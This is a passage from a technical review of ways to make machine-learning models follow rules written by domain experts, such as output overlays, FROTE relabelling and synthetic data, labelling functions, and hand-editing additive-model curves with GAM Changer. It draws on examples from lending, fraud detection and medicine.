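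A less obvious limit is that none of the experiments included a change of policy. The correct labels stayed the same throughout, and the rules made up for missing training data. The lender's problem, in which old labels are wrong under the new policy, motivated the method but was not tested.

Daly and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the soft and hard answers as a sign that the model needs retraining. The overlay already computes both, so the lender could track how often they differ without waiting for any loan to be repaid. If they differ for 10 of the 200 applicants a rule covers in March and for 80 of 200 in June, the model is probably out of date. But a bad rule or a run of applicants with missed payments would produce the same gap, so someone would need to read a sample of the disagreements before retraining the model.

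### Adjusting the model's score

An overlay can also adjust the model's score instead of its input. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for fraud detectors at eBay. Language models wrote the rules after reading summaries of the detector's structure and of the features it gave too little weight. One rule applies to certain groups of buyers when one address has had many failed payments within 14 days, which may mean someone is testing stolen cards.

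The strength of each rule comes from data. A rule's lift is the fraud rate among the transactions it covers divided by the fraud rate among all transactions in the same range of scores. If *p* is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted score *p*\* is

log(*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + Σ log(lift),

where the sum runs over the rules that match. Each matching rule therefore multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by its lift. A transaction with a score of 0.5 has odds of 1, and a rule with a lift of 3 raises the odds to 3 and the score to 0.75. The software then converts the result back to the detector's usual scale, so the existing threshold for raising an alert still works.

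This protects the system from a user who overestimates a rule, since a rule that covers no more fraud than average has a lift of 1 and changes nothing. But it would not suit the officer's change of policy, because the old records show rejections for people aged 27 to 30, and lift measured on those records would count against the new rule.

In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, the detector had been trained only on transactions that earlier filters approved. Even the gentlest further training on similar data lowered recall (the share of fraud caught) by 7.69 percentage points at the same precision, while the overlay raised it by 2.26 points. They also fitted an overlay to an older production model using one month of data and tested it by replaying the next seven months. At equal recall, the overlay raised precision every month and by 5.64 points overall, although the improvement was within the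 margin of error in two months.

On a public benchmark without that mismatch between training and test data, the overlay made almost no difference, raising precision by 0.02 to 0.30 points. Full retraining raised it by 0.08 to 0.71 points but usually lowered recall. The case for a soft overlay is therefore strongest where retraining data are biased or unavailable. eBay had not deployed the overlay, and the study did not compare the language models' rules with rules from fraud analysts. The rules with the highest lift came from the language model whose rules helped least on later transactions, so a high lift is weak evidence that a rule will keep working.

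### Rule tables that keep growing

Every edit adds a row to the overlay's table, and the computation per prediction grows with the table. In Daly and colleagues' design, the software searches the whole table when no edit applies to an applicant. Checking a few conditions takes little time, but each edit that applies and disagrees with the prediction requires another run of the model. If there are ten such edits and none changes the answer, the software runs the model eleven times. The extra runs hardly matter for a logistic regression, but they could for a large neural network that has to answer while a customer waits. The experiments measured accuracy but did not measure response time.

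Some rules take a lot of computation even without extra runs of the model. Aparício and colleagues give the example of a condition on a customer's average spending over the past month, which the system has to calculate from past transactions. They also explain that rules become less accurate as fraudsters change tactics, so an alert rule that was accurate when an expert wrote it may end up flagging only legitimate payments.

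Their software searches for rules to switch off, evaluating combinations instead of single rules because removing one lets lower-priority rules take effect. At one online merchant it removed about half of 193 rules while keeping at least 95 per cent of the original recall. At another it removed about 80 per cent while keeping the false-alarm rate low. People wrote these rules and used them in production for years, so the results are better evidence about real rule tables than any simulation. They suggest that people add rules much more readily than they remove them. However, the tests of the reduced sets used past transactions.

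Rules that refuse people are the hardest to prune, because their mistakes are hard to detect. At the first merchant, automatic declines outnumbered confirmed frauds by about 14 to 1, and nobody learned whether most of the declined payments were legitimate. Similarly, a lender can check whether loans made under an "approve" rule are repaid, but not whether applicants turned away by a "reject" rule would have repaid.

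Stored edits also stay in the table after retraining, when the surrogate rules they corrected may be gone. This is harmless if the new model already approves 28-year-olds, because its prediction matches the target and the overlay does nothing. But if the new model's boundary has moved to 33, the software will still set ages to 31, and soft answers that used to be approvals will become rejections. A narrowing edit will also keep flipping labels between two thresholds that no longer appear in any explanation.

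Daly and colleagues suggest that once the training data reflect the new policy, the developers could turn a stored edit into a constraint on training. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), which concerns edits to a model's weights, is stricter about edits that remain after their model is changed. Each edit carries a hash of the model it was written for, a short fingerprint that changes if the model does, and the software does not apply the edit to any other model. An overlay could store the same fingerprint. Disabling a rule that enforces a legal requirement would be risky, however, because the lender would fall back on a model that might break the law. It would be better to keep applying the rule and alert its author that the model has changed.

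## Retraining the model on data changed to fit the rule

An overlay corrects the model's output for each applicant but leaves the mistake in the model. A lender that expects to keep a new policy for years may prefer a model that has learned it. The developers can change the training data to follow the officer's rule and retrain the model. This works with any learning algorithm, even a proprietary one whose workings the lender can't see, but it makes the officer's rule a soft rule.

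### Past cases that contradict the rule

Suppose the lender has 10,000 past applications, and 200 of them satisfy the clause "age > 26 AND income > 50,000 AND education = master's". The lender approved 80 of these and rejected 120, so 120 labels contradict the new rule. Alkan and colleagues consider three ways to treat them before retraining:

| Option | Covered cases labelled "approve" | Covered cases labelled "reject" |
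|---|---|---|
| Keep | 80 | 120 |
| Relabel | 200 | 0 |
| Drop | 80 | 0 |

Relabelling gives the learning algorithm the most examples of the new policy, and Alkan and colleagues use it in all but one of their experiments. Dropping avoids recording decisions that the lender never made, but it leaves fewer examples in the region where the boundary has to move. Some organisations won't alter or delete records, to protect data integrity, so they have to keep the 120 rejections and add enough new approvals to outweigh them. Results varied more between runs when Alkan and colleagues kept or dropped the contradictory cases than when they relabelled them.

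Relabelling applies the rule to everyone it covers, whatever the reason for the original decision. If the lender rejected some of the 120 people for missed payments, their rejections become approvals, and the model learns to give missed payments less weight. An officer who only wanted to change the age limit should relabel just the applicants aged 27 to 30, and should probably leave out those with a bad payment record.

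The lender also has to relabel the data it uses to test the edit. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated a compliance system that screens bank customers and must adapt when a regulator reinterprets a rule. A program proposed changes to the system, and a check admitted only those that significantly reduced errors on past cases. When Akhtyamov relabelled the past cases by applying the new rule to the stored facts, the check admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. With the old labels, the check rejected every proposal. But relabelling makes the whole process depend on the rule, and Akhtyamov warns that if the rule is encoded wrongly, the system will faithfully adapt to the mistake.

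### Generating new cases

Relabelling can't help much if the lender has hardly any past applicants of the kind the rule describes. FROTE, the method of Alkan and colleagues, fills the gap with synthetic cases. It adapts SMOTE, a 2002 technique for generating extra examples of a rare class, and works as follows:

1. FROTE collects the past cases that each rule covers. If a rule covers fewer than six, FROTE relaxes the rule by removing conditions until it covers enough.
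2. It picks a batch of these cases, usually at random. For each one, it finds the five most similar cases that satisfy the same rule and chooses one of them.
3. It creates a synthetic case between the two.
4. It labels the synthetic case according to the rule.
5. It retrains the model on the current data plus the new batch.
6. It keeps the batch if an overall score improves and discards it otherwise.
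7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until it has added as many cases as the user allows or has retrained the model a set number of times.

For a numerical feature, FROTE calculates the synthetic value as

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>base</sub> + ω(*x*<sub>neighbour</sub> − *x*<sub>base</sub>),

where ω is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the base applicant is 27, earns 52,000 and has spent two years in the current job, while the neighbour is 31, earns 60,000 and has spent six years. With ω = 0.25, the synthetic applicant is 28, earns 54,000 and has spent three years in the job. Both real applicants satisfy the clause, so any applicant between them does too. For a category such as occupation, FROTE uses the most common value among the neighbours.

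Years in the job rise with age here, as they do in real applications. This is an advantage over the overlay, which changes only the age.

Relaxing a rule makes the synthetic cases somewhat less realistic. Suppose only four past applicants satisfy the officer's clause, but 300 satisfy it without the condition on education. FROTE would use those 300 as its starting cases and set "education = master's" on each synthetic applicant, because synthetic cases must satisfy the original rule. The synthetic applicants would have master's degrees, but their occupations and job histories would be those of people who mostly don't have one. If real applicants with master's degrees look different, the model may learn to apply the policy to people unlike those it is meant to cover.

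FROTE lets the user limit the number of retraining rounds and the amount of synthetic data. With 10,000 applications, a limit of 200 rounds and an allowance of 50 per cent extra data, it adds at most 5,000 synthetic cases in batches of 25. One edit can therefore require training the model 200 times, which is practical for a logistic regression but could be prohibitive for a large neural network. Alkan and colleagues stopped any run that exceeded 24 hours.

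The rule editor in *AIMEE* takes the same approach, relabelling cases and generating synthetic ones when a user edits a rule.

### How FROTE scores an edit

Alkan and colleagues score an edit on two measures. Model-rule agreement is the share of covered cases on which the model predicts what the rule specifies. Outside-coverage performance is the model's F1 score on the cases that no rule covers, judged against their original labels. The overall score weights each part by the share of cases it applies to:

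score = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> Pr(rule *r* covers a case) × agreement with rule *r* + Pr(no rule covers a case) × outside-coverage performance.

Suppose an edit raises agreement with one rule from 0.40 to 0.95, while performance on data the rule doesn't cover falls from 0.90 to 0.88. Whether the score improves depends on what share of the data the rule covers.

| Weight on agreement | Score before | Score after |
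|---|---|---|
| 10% (rule covers 10% of cases) | 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.850 | 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.887 |
| 2% (rule covers 2% of cases) | 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.890 | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.88 = 0.881 |
| 50% (FROTE's own setting) | 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.650 | 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.915 |

The officer's rule covers 200 of 10,000 applications, or 2 per cent. If we treat performance outside the rule's coverage as accuracy, the edit corrects 110 decisions under the rule and makes 196 others wrong. The corrections would equal the new errors if the rule covered about 3.5 per cent of applications.

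FROTE weights the two parts equally while it runs, because the true coverage, the share of future cases the rules will cover, is unknown. The edit then looks like a large improvement at any coverage, so FROTE would accept batches that leave the lender with more wrong decisions overall. A lender could replace the equal weights with its own estimate of coverage. But if the new policy is a legal requirement, the lender may accept the 196 errors, because the weighted score gives a breach of the law the same weight as any other mistake.

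FROTE also calculates the score on the training data, including the synthetic cases it has already added. A flexible model can almost memorize those cases, so a batch may pass the check without improving predictions for new applicants.

### What the experiments found

Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public data sets, with 569 to 45,222 cases and two to seven classes each. They used logistic regression, random forests and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

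Alkan and colleagues generated the rules for these experiments instead of having people write them. They fitted surrogate rules to each model, then altered them at random by reversing an operator, changing a value and adding a condition from another rule. "IF age > 30 AND income > 50,000 THEN approve" might become "IF age < 47 AND income > 50,000 AND occupation = sales THEN approve". They kept 100 altered rules per data set, each covering between 5 and 25 per cent of the cases, and drew from these for each run. The altered rules can be stranger than anything an expert would write. The 5 per cent minimum also excludes narrow rules like the officer's, for which the equal weighting is riskiest.

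FROTE scored better than relabelling alone on all eight data sets and with all three types of model, although not in every run. The gains were largest when the training data contained no cases covered by the rule, because there was then nothing to relabel. They were also larger for logistic regression, which can change its decision boundary only by adjusting weights that apply to every case.

Averaged over all runs with random selection, agreement with logistic regression rose by between 0.024 on the mushroom data and 0.354 on the wine data compared with the data FROTE started from, while outside-coverage performance fell by at most 0.026. Random forests gained less agreement, between 0.002 and 0.074, but lost almost no outside-coverage performance. They also needed synthetic data equal to only about 1 per cent of the original data set or less, while logistic regression needed up to 36 per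 cent.

Alkan and colleagues split the data in a way that probably exaggerates the overall gains. They put a fifth of the uncovered cases in the test set, along with every covered case they had not used for training. If a rule covers 10 per cent of the data and none of those cases go into training, covered cases make up 36 per cent of the test set. If 40 per cent of them go into training, the share is 25 per cent. The same rise in agreement therefore adds more to the overall gain when the training data contain fewer covered cases, which explains part of FROTE's advantage there. A lender whose future applicants resemble its past ones would see a smaller gain.

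FROTE still improved the score with as many as 20 rules at once. On some data sets, though, Alkan and colleagues could not find 15 or 20 rules that were consistent with one another, so the evidence for large rule sets comes from fewer data sets.

They also tried choosing starting cases more selectively, favouring those near the decision boundary. This method beat random choice in 8 of the 24 combinations of data set and model, lost in 11 and tied in 5, although it usually added fewer cases. They suggest that it may fit the training data too closely.

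Alkan and colleagues report that there is generally a point after which adding more synthetic data reduces overall performance more than it increases agreement with the rule. This happens when too many cases of one class fall inside the region of another, and the point varies with the model and the data. A developer can look for it by using held-out data to plot agreement with the rule and performance on cases the rule doesn't cover as separate curves while synthetic cases are added.

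All these gains depend on the rules being right. Alkan and colleagues scored each test case covered by a rule against the rule's label instead of the original one, so a model that learned a bad rule perfectly would get a perfect score for agreement. This is reasonable for a change of policy, where the rule defines the correct answer. It is less reasonable when an expert writes a rule from experience and may be mistaken, which Alkan and colleagues examine in one small experiment. Teso and colleagues observe that methods for editing models typically assume high-quality feedback.

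### Comparison with the overlay

Alkan and colleagues compared FROTE with Daly and colleagues' overlay on the three data sets with two classes. Each of the 50 runs used three altered rules, and the training data included half of the cases those rules covered. The table gives the average change in the overall score.

| Data set | Model | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
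| | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| | LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| | LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| | Random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
| | LightGBM | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

Alkan and colleagues report that for random forests on the Adult data, which record people's incomes, the soft overlay gained 0.114 and FROTE gained 0.036. This contradicts their conclusion that FROTE performed significantly better than both versions of the overlay on all data sets.

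FROTE's gain of 0.240 with LightGBM on the same data also looks doubtful. It is several times larger than FROTE's other gains, yet it varied between runs by about as much as the two Adult results above it. The decimal point may be in the wrong place, in which case the soft overlay did better there too. The detailed results seem to contain a similar error, an agreement gain of 0.880 next to gains of 0.080 and 0.097.

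The hard overlay did badly because of cases that no rule covered. On the breast cancer data, its performance on those cases fell by 0.27 to 0.31, depending on the model. A plain override could not cause this, since it changes only the cases it covers. The likely cause is that the overlay also flips the labels of cases that satisfy only the old clause. When the new clause is a random alteration, the two clauses can describe quite different groups, and the overlay then flips predictions for many cases the user never mentioned. The losses are a good reason to avoid that step, but they don't show that hard rules in general harm other cases.

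The comparison's setup also favored FROTE. Daly and colleagues designed the overlay for small adjustments, and Alkan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may have been too far from the model's boundaries for the overlay to work well. They suggest using both methods, with an overlay as a short-term patch until the rules are built into the model. The lender would use the overlay to approve 28-year-olds from the first day of the policy, then remove it after retraining.

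### Relabelling when the rule needs judgement

A script can apply a rule such as "age > 26" to old records, but not a rule against advertisements that exploit parents' anxiety about school results. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at the Chinese technology company Tencent, which has a large archive of advertisements labelled before such policies existed and a small number of examples labelled under the new ones.

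Their system has models debate the old labels. The model in training argues that an old advertisement breaks a new policy, and a second model argues that it complies. A third model reads both arguments along with the relevant policy text and labelled examples, then assigns a new label. The first model trains on these revised labels. Ji and colleagues measured recall, here the share of violations that the model catches, for old and new policies separately:

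| Training data | Recall on old policies | Recall on new policies |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels only | 0.858 | 0.443 |
| New examples only | 0.432 | 0.748 |
| New examples and 40% of the old data | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| ARGUS | 0.841 | 0.836 |

Training only on new examples halved recall on the old policies, a loss that FROTE's outside-coverage term is meant to detect. Mixing in old data restored most of the lost recall, but some of the old labels still marked advertisements as acceptable that the new policies forbid. In a live trial on a small part of Tencent's traffic, human experts found that the share of violations getting through fell from 1.42 to 0.92 per cent. Because the policies and advertisements were real, this result is more informative about practice than tests with randomly altered rules. However, the third model interprets the policy in each case, and any misinterpretation enters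 the training data.

*SingGuard* (2026) uses relabelling to prepare a safety filter for policies that don't exist yet. The filter receives its rules as text. During training, a language model edits existing rules, for example by adding an exemption, and the developers relabel the examples to match. If a label and the edited rule disagree, they discard the example or send the rule back for revision. A lender could use the same check to catch mistakes in a relabelling script.

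### Labelling functions

In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) use rules called labelling functions to label raw data for a first model. A labelling function is a small program that takes a case and returns either a label or nothing. One example looks for sentences in medical papers that report that a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the chemical and the disease, the function returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it returns nothing.

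The functions can be wrong, and they can disagree about the same case. Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree and disagree, without using any true labels. If four functions usually agree and a fifth usually contradicts them, the fifth gets less weight. Snorkel then turns the weighted votes into a probability for each label and trains a model on those probabilities. This weighting improved the final models by 5.81 per cent over counting every vote equally.

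Snorkel's method of settling disagreements would hinder a change of policy. Suppose the lender has four labelling functions that describe how its officers used to decide, and an officer adds a fifth with the new age limit. The fifth function will disagree with the others about applicants aged 27 to 30, so Snorkel will tend to rate it as inaccurate. FROTE instead assumes that the user's rule is right and changes the data to match.

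Studies of labelling functions have the advantage that real people wrote the rules. In a user study by Ratner and colleagues, specialists built models 2.8 times faster with labelling functions, and the models performed 45.5 per cent better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. The benefit depends on the task. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) counted how many hand-labelled examples a model needs to match one trained on labelling functions. Fewer than 200 were enough on four of six older benchmarks. On two harder tasks with 31 and 77 classes, the model needed more than 1,000. Labelling functions may therefore add little for a lender with only two classes and a few hundred reliable decisions under the new policy.

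Language models can now write labelling functions too, as in *ScriptoriumWS* (2025). *SALUS* (2026) uses labelling functions to look for errors in the existing labels of a benchmark for translating questions into database queries. The same approach could help a lender find old decisions that need relabelling when no single rule identifies them all.

### Counterexamples from corrected explanations

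An officer who wants the model to ignore postcodes may still agree with a particular rejection, and so have no new label to give. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes CAIPI, a method that turns such a correction into training data. CAIPI shows the user a prediction and the features that influenced it most, and the user marks any that should not matter. The software then makes several copies of the case, each with a different value for the marked feature but the same label. In the loan example, the copies would have different postcodes but the same rejection, so the postcode would no longer help the model to predict it.

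Teso and Kersting tested these copies on 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the original pictures relied on the patch and got only 48 per cent of the test pictures right. Adding one copy of each training picture with a random patch raised accuracy to 82 per cent, and adding more copies raised it to about 85 per cent.

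These corrections came from a program that knew exactly where the patches were and corrected every training picture. A person would correct far fewer cases and miss some of the irrelevant features. Teso and Kersting recruited 17 students to study how explanations affected their trust in a model, but did not have them make any corrections.

Copies of this kind also need a model that can drop a feature. In another test, Teso and Kersting used small coloured images that two rules classified equally well, and supplied corrections in favour of one rule. The corrections had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but clearly steered a similar classifier that tends to use only a few. If the copies change only the postcode, the model can still infer the neighbourhood from income and occupation, which often vary with it.

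## Editing the curves of an additive model by hand

If the lender's model has parts simple enough to read, an officer can change them directly and skip both the overlay and the retraining. The usual choice is a generalized additive model, which adds up one learned curve per feature:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>).

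Here *p* is the predicted probability, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The constant β<sub>0</sub> sets the starting point, and each curve *f* gives the amount one feature adds or subtracts. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The curves are often staircases, with one value for each narrow range, or bin, of the feature. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version of this model, also has terms for some pairs of features and displays them as heat maps.

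Because the model adds its parts, the effect of an edit is easy to work out. If the officer raises the age curve by 0.4 between 27 and 30, the log-odds rise by 0.4 for every applicant in that age range and stay the same for everyone else. The officer also edits the model itself, not a surrogate, so fidelity is not a concern.

A curve edit can't replace a feedback rule, though. It applies to everyone within a range of one feature, so raising the age curve also helps applicants without a master's degree, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone is approved. It suits an officer who only wants age to stop counting against people between 26 and 30, while missed payments count as much as before.

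### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method, which learned rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide admissions would turn away patients with asthma, who would then miss the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

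Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, but they couldn't see what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

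Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a term that anyone could see and remove. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason.

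Suppose the asthma term is −0.5 and a user sets it to zero. These figures are illustrative:

| Patient with asthma | Log-odds before | Risk before | Log-odds after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise fairly healthy | −2.5 | 7.6% | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Very ill | 0.0 | 50.0% | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount for both patients, but the risk rises by about 4 percentage points for one and 12 for the other. A user who thinks in percentages could easily misjudge the size of an edit.

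Zero is also a cautious guess, because asthma probably raises the risk for patients who don't get intensive care, but the data contain too few such patients to show by how much. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive. The model needs repair only when a hospital uses it to decide what care to give.

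### Editing with GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves in a web browser without writing code. The user loads a trained model and a sample of cases, selects part of a curve, and drags it up or down or applies one of these operations:

| Operation | Effect on the selected part | Example from a medical model |
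|---|---|---|
| Align | Flattens it to the value at one end, or to the average | Give pneumonia patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones |
| Interpolate | Joins the two ends with a straight line | Smooth out a jump in pneumonia risk at age 87 |
| Make monotone | Forces it to rise or fall throughout, changing it as little as possible | Make sepsis risk rise with breathing rate once the rate is above normal |
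| Delete | Sets it to zero | Remove the effect of asthma |

The monotone operation averages the values of neighbouring bins that are in the wrong order, weighting each value by the number of cases in its bin. For example, if risk should rise with age, but a bin with 30 patients has a value of 0.20 and the next, with 10 patients, has 0.10, the operation sets both to 0.175.

After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the cases in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows which other features distinguish the affected cases from the rest. Users can undo any edit or return to an earlier version, and the tool keeps a history with a note on each change.

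Accuracy figures for smaller groups matter because most edits affect few people. When the researchers raised the risk for pneumonia patients over 100, accuracy on a sample of 5,000 fell by only 0.0004. But the edit affected 28 of those patients and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The physician on the call didn't know whether the model was wrong about people over 100, who may be unusually resilient. The team made the edit as a precaution because they had no good evidence that these patients could safely go without care.

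Another physician edited a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict which of them should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicted lower risk when blood pressure was very far below normal, and the physician raised the predicted risk for those readings. Many of them are probably measurement errors, but the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues say they would weigh this trade-off differently in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Both physicians belonged to the research team. The team planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there, so the paper has no results for patients.

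Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. These ratings come from people who already built additive models at work and had answered an advertisement on the page of a library for building such models. The study didn't test whether their edits improved the model.

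The study showed how much editors can disagree. The model gave a lower chance of repayment to applicants with almost no debt, and one suggested task was to raise that part of the curve. Five participants thought the pattern made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one because they thought a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. A third left it alone, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried about giving editors this much freedom: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

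### Patterns that survive in other curves

Editing one curve does not change the others, even if they reflect the same pattern. In the pneumonia model, if a user deletes the asthma term, the chronic lung disease term still lowers the predicted risk of a patient who has both conditions.

Garve, in *Monotone models*, a discussion on the GitHub page of the InterpretML library, trained an explainable boosting machine on data with a duplicated feature. The model split the effect between the two copies. A lender's records rarely contain exact copies, but age and years since leaving school come close. Suppose each extra ten years of age goes with a rise of 1.0 in the log-odds of approval, and an officer decides that age shouldn't count:

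| Model | Age curve | Curve for years since school | Total rise per ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Age curve flattened by hand | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrained with the age curve held flat | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The hand edit removes half of the pattern. Retraining restores the whole pattern, while the age curve on the screen stays flat. In the same discussion, Caruana gives a similar warning about models trained with a constraint on one of two correlated features. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* therefore recommends waiting until after training to force a curve to rise or fall consistently. But Caruana says constraints during training work best for lenders and others who need every curve to rise or fall consistently.

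Pair terms can also preserve a pattern. InterpretML's function for making a curve monotone leaves them unchanged, and the documentation advises omitting them for any feature that must be monotone throughout. They are also hard to edit by eye. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that learned pair terms are often too irregular for people to check against what they know, and restricts each one to a single smooth bump. The restricted model was about as accurate as an ordinary additive model on six benchmarks. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, let developers limit which features interact, so that a single curve can show a feature's whole effect. For correlated features, *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) points to a training penalty on curves that move together. This could help the officer by gathering a shared effect in one place, but someone would still have to decide whether that effect belongs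 in the model.

### When a correct edit lowers accuracy

As with the lender's change of policy, a correct edit can lower a model's score on held-out data. A model that treats asthma as protective would score better on the pneumonia records, because patients with asthma died less often in those records.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, measured a much larger loss than the physicians saw. Their model predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, using data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. It lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was very shallow, although wet ground is more likely to slide. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep, and only two of those slid. The researchers redrew three curves and parts of three pair terms to match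 the physics.

After the edits, accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, and 78 of these new errors were false alarms. At one site close to a river, the original model correctly predicted no sliding, mainly because it treated strong shaking near a river as evidence against sliding. The edited model treated it as evidence for sliding and wrongly predicted that the site would slide.

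Hsiao and colleagues suggest that something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected these sites, and that the original model was right for the wrong reason. If so, the edited model could do better than the original in another city, where shallow groundwater doesn't coincide with firm soil. But they tested only on Christchurch, where the edited model lost accuracy, so this benefit remains untested. Data from a second earthquake would be a fairer test, and adding soil type to the model would probably help more than redrawing curves.

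### Curves distorted by missing values

Some strange curves come from the way people record data. In the pneumonia records, 91 per cent of patients have no recorded heart rate, mostly because staff considered it normal, and the data set codes these missing values as zero. No patient has a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model fills in the curve for this range from the abnormal rates on either side and adds 0.22 to the log-odds, so it treats a normal heart rate as a sign of higher risk.

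Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, repaired the curve by lowering its value in this range to about −0.04, the value for patients coded as zero. Held-out accuracy can't show any benefit, because no patient in the data falls in the range. The edit would start to affect predictions once a hospital began recording normal heart rates.

An edit can't repair every such curve. In a set of intensive care records, 60 per cent of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen. Most of them were breathing well, so doctors hadn't ordered the test. Someone had filled the gaps with the average, 323.6, which is worrying when it is a patient's true value. The risk curve drops sharply at that point. Raising it would overstate the risk for the healthy patients with filled-in values, but leaving it low endangers patients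 whose true ratio is near 323. Because the two groups share one point on the curve, missing values need their own code in the data.

More sophisticated ways of filling the gaps did worse. Two popular methods gave the healthy patients a spread of low ratios, which lowered the predicted risk for really ill patients across a much wider range. This damage was also harder to spot than a single sharp drop. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) avoids filling gaps by adding separate terms for missing values. It also proves that filling gaps perfectly can still lose useful information, since a doctor's decision to skip a test can itself help predict the outcome. Separate terms let an editor correct the curve for measured patients without affecting the others.

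### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many different sets of curves can fit the same data almost equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed the same on test data. Researchers call the collection of near-best models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set contains a model with the curve a user wants, the user can choose that model and lose almost no accuracy.

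Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to search this set. They write a model as a list of numbers ω, with one number for each step of each curve. In their examples, a model belongs to the set if its loss, which combines prediction error with a penalty for complicated curves, is at most 1 per cent above the lowest possible. They approximate the set by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions, with centre ω<sub>c</sub> and a shape given by a matrix *Q*. When a user asks for curves ω<sub>req</sub>, the software finds the closest model inside the ellipsoid:

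minimise ‖ω − ω<sub>req</sub>‖² subject to (ω − ω<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*Q*(ω − ω<sub>c</sub>) ≤ 1.

In a diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. The software took 0.04 seconds to find an equally good model in which the curve only falls. A model with the jump completely flattened lay outside the set, so when asked for one, the software returned the nearest model, which kept a small step. Building the ellipsoid took between 5 and 18 minutes on three other data sets, but a developer only has to build it once for many requests. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents this reuse as the main advantage over ordinary training, which has to solve a new problem each time the user gives feedback.

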